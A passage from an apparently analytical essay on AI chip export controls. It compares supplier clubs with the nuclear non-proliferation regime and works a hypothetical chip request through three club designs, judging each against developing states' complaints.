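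In AI, the equivalent of the protocol might be a set of checks like those Belfield proposes, which include a chip registry, random audits and inspections of large data centres. A government's refusal to accept them would confirm the prediction only if the government linked it to the export controls, because a refusal could have other causes. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry opposed inspections under the biological weapons convention for fear of losing trade secrets, and a cloud company could have the same worry.

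### A powerful sponsor and the limits of openness

A large state that has lost access to a technology gains votes and respectability by speaking for developing states as well as itself, and they gain a sponsor with diplomats and money. China's General Assembly resolutions on peaceful uses fit this pattern, but they are weak evidence from the nuclear field because China's own grievance was probably the chip controls. The earlier nuclear record has few similar cases.

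This prediction mostly describes what is already happening with AI. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 China's top diplomat called for a global AI cooperation organisation while the G7 governments were discussing "trusted partner" access to American models. When the Assembly adopted the fourth peaceful-uses resolution that December, a Chinese spokesman said the resolution set out specific requirements for removing undue restrictions (万 and 曹).

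It is less clear how many governments will follow. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that on 25 November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a draft on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI, over US and EU objections. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions. China's peaceful-uses text received 105 votes in 2024. The texts differ, and only the 2024 vote was in the full Assembly, but the gap suggests that developing states do not support every proposal for a larger UN role.

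A better test would come if the United States relaxed its controls on China. If China then lost interest in the resolutions, that would show it had sponsored them because of its own dispute, and the other objectors would lose their sponsor.

Publishing the rules answers a complaint about secrecy but leaves the same governments in charge. The NSG now has a detailed website in five of the six UN languages, yet the Non-Aligned Movement still calls export control regimes "non inclusive". Openness may even strengthen the complaint about exclusion, because once suppliers encourage other states to copy their rules, those states have a better reason to want a say in them.

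There is less evidence that openness softens the complaint. The American chip rules are already more open than the London guidelines were, since the government publishes them and accepts comments. In September 2026, developing nations were asking for a greater role in writing the rules for AI (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026). One would expect this complaint when the rules are public but few take part in writing them.

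### Which way the differences push

**Chips serve the whole economy.** Nuclear controls mainly restricted enrichment and reprocessing, which most developing states never tried to buy. Hospitals, banks, factories and ministries can all use AI, so chip controls would give many more governments something to lose. That makes the charge of deprivation more serious and gives a sponsor a larger audience. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, delegates warned that fragmentation could isolate emerging markets and concentrate advanced computing in rich economies (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*).

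A club could reduce the pressure by controlling very little. Belfield cites an estimate that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. But these shares don't measure how much a country loses without the best chips.

**Supply is more concentrated.** According to Belfield, each dual-use item on the NSG's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. *Article VI* of a draft AI treaty from If Anyone Builds It puts TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips at around 90 per cent. A buyer that one supplier refuses may have no other supplier. This concentration strengthens the charges of exclusion and deprivation, and it lets suppliers run an effective club without inviting any buyers.

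Belfield does not expect this concentration to change in the foreseeable future, but AI Frontiers considers it temporary. Experts in the AFP report *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) said that tighter restrictions reduce China's access in the short term and give it more reason to develop its own chips. If China exported good substitutes, other buyers would lose less when the club refused them, and the club would have less power over them. Complaints about deprivation should then weaken, while those about double standards and exclusion could continue.

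**Suppliers can rent out computing and cut it off.** A country that cannot buy chips may still be able to rent time on them abroad, which reduces its loss. The supplier keeps the hardware, so it may be willing to rent to a buyer it would not sell to. But the supplier can end a rental at once, whereas a reactor keeps running for a year or more on the fuel already inside it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes an American rule which shows that governments are willing to restrict rentals as well as sales.

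Suppliers could keep similar control over chips they have sold. Belfield describes a chip that needs a regularly renewed digital certificate and slows down or stops without one. Buyers would probably argue over whether access that depends on the supplier fulfils the promise, much as non-aligned states argued that a supply of fuel could not replace the right to make it.

Built-in controls also weaken the prediction about verification. Belfield suggests that suppliers could require location checks to be built into chips before they leave the factory. Verification would then depend less on the buying government's cooperation, though that government could still keep inspectors out of its data centres.

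**AI has no equivalent of comprehensive safeguards.** No agreed method exists for confirming that a country uses its AI chips only for permitted purposes. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, point out that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that nothing in the nuclear field resembles releasing a trained model's weights. But Baker, also reviewed by Hatz, thinks verification could become manageable if it focuses on hardware.

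Even a workable method would take time to negotiate. The IAEA had existed for thirteen years before states agreed on its model for comprehensive inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that the nuclear regime took decades to build and still has significant gaps, while AI is developing faster.

Without an accepted inspection system, a buyer cannot prove that it is in good standing, and suppliers must rely on their own judgement. This makes unequal treatment more likely but harder to prove, because critics have no common standard for showing that two buyers are alike. Objectors would also lose one of their best arguments from the nuclear debate, that they have already accepted every inspection the treaty requires.

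**Parties to an AI treaty may give up less.** Non-nuclear-weapon states renounced nuclear weapons and could say that suppliers owed them something in return. An AI treaty might ask its parties only to adopt safety rules. Access would then look more like aid, which donors usually feel free to refuse, than something the parties were owed. They would have a weaker case that denying them access breached the treaty, and an exemption for a country outside it would be less offensive. If the treaty instead required most parties never to train the most advanced models, their claim to access would be about as strong as that of the non-nuclear-weapon states.

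Together, the differences should make the complaint about lost access stronger than it was in the nuclear case. The legal complaint could be weaker, depending mostly on what the parties give up.

### A request for 20,000 chips

An example shows how the design of a club affects the four charges. All the numbers and events in it are invented.

A hypothetical AI treaty has 100 parties. One clause commits them to "facilitate access" to AI, and another bans exports of advanced chips to any data centre that has not passed a security inspection. The eight parties that make the chips, or the machines needed to produce them, have formed a club.

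One of the other 92 parties asks to buy 20,000 advanced chips. It is in good standing, and its data centre has passed the inspection. It wants 16,000 for its universities, hospitals and companies, and 4,000 for a foreign tenant that suppliers suspect of working for a hostile army. If the sale fails, the buyer can rent computing from abroad equal to 12,000 chips.

The eight suppliers are a closed club with its own criteria. They have agreed to sell only if they are satisfied about every tenant, which the treaty does not require. They refuse the whole order because of the suspected tenant, and each promises not to undercut the others. A year earlier, they waived the same criterion for a friendly state outside the treaty.

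If the club can only interpret the export clause, the eight decide which chips it covers and what counts as passing the inspection. They have no common rule about tenants, so the order meets all the club's requirements. Any supplier can still refuse the order under its own law, but the others have not promised to refuse it too.

**In this version, a treaty body can review the club's refusals.** The suppliers apply the same criterion about tenants and have granted the same waiver, but the buyer can appeal to a panel of nine parties, three of them from the club. The panel has 60 days to examine the evidence in private and can ask the supplier to reconsider, but it cannot order a sale. The panel finds good evidence against the tenant but no reason to refuse the remaining chips. The supplier accepts this and sells 16,000 chips.

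| Charge | Closed club | Club that interprets a clause | Club with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | Arguable, since suppliers refused the whole order because of one-fifth of it | Weak against the club; possible against a government that refuses alone | Largely answered once the supplier follows the finding |
| Double standard | Proved by the waiver | The club has no extra criterion to waive, but one government can still favour its friends | The panel can criticise the waiver but cannot undo it |
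| Exclusion | Proved, since 92 parties had no part in writing the criterion | Reduced, since all 100 accepted the clause, though only eight interpret it | Reduced, since other parties help to judge refusals but do not write the criteria |
| Deprivation | 20,000 chips refused, or a shortfall of 8,000 after renting | None if a supplier sells; otherwise the same as in the closed club | 4,000 chips refused and up to 60 days lost |

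The closed club does worst on all four charges, although its security concern is real. Its mistake is to waive a rule for an outsider and then apply the same rule when it refuses to supply 16,000 chips that raised no concern.

The club that interprets a clause looks best to the buyer, but it has two weaknesses. First, if a supplier sells all 20,000 chips, the suspected tenant gets its 4,000. Nuclear suppliers learned from Iraq that a buyer can meet every formal requirement and still be dangerous. Second, the design protects the buyer only if several suppliers can fill the order. If one government controls all the suitable chips, its refusal has the same effect as a refusal by the whole club. This is the more likely case because chip supply is now so concentrated.

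Review by a panel is the best way to handle this order because it separates the suspicious part from the rest. But the nuclear record cannot show whether such a panel would work, since neither the NPT nor the NSG has one. Suppliers would be reluctant to show the panel secret intelligence, and without that evidence it would have to trust the supplier or side with the buyer. A panel that needed consensus could also deadlock.

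The speed of appeals would matter more than in nuclear trade because, as Belfield notes, a generation of chips can become outdated within months or a few years. If the panel took two years instead of 60 days, the buyer could win its appeal and receive chips it no longer wanted.

### A club without an access promise

Suppliers could avoid part of this argument by making no promise of access, since buyers could not then accuse them of breaking one. The charge of a double standard would also be weaker, because no buyer would have a treaty right to better treatment than an outsider. It would be harder to measure how much buyers had been deprived of without agreement on what they should receive.

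The current American chip controls are a rough test of this idea, since no treaty promises access to those chips. Critics have still complained of exclusion and lost access, and have found other legal arguments. In December 2022, two months after the first controls, China requested consultations with the United States at the World Trade Organization.

Critics can also borrow the NPT's promise of access. In their joint declaration of September 2024, China and 53 African countries called the peaceful use of technology "an inalienable right conferred by international law on all countries", which extends the language of Article IV to all technology and every state. The claim is legally weak because Article IV covers only nuclear energy and the NPT's parties, but 54 governments endorsed it. A club without an access promise would therefore probably face fewer legal objections but nearly as many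 political ones.

It would also have less to offer in return for cooperation. Belfield treats access to advanced chips as a key reason for states to accept safety rules and inspections. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviews, similarly propose an "NPT+" that would limit the spread of advanced AI but share its benefits. They acknowledge that relying on a club of advanced states could deepen global inequality.

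Suppliers might do better with a small, precise promise, such as a fixed amount of computing power each year for every party that passes an inspection. Buyers could check whether they had received it, and suppliers could refuse larger requests without breaking the promise. Developing states might still consider the amount too low, but the dispute would be over a number instead of the meaning of "access".
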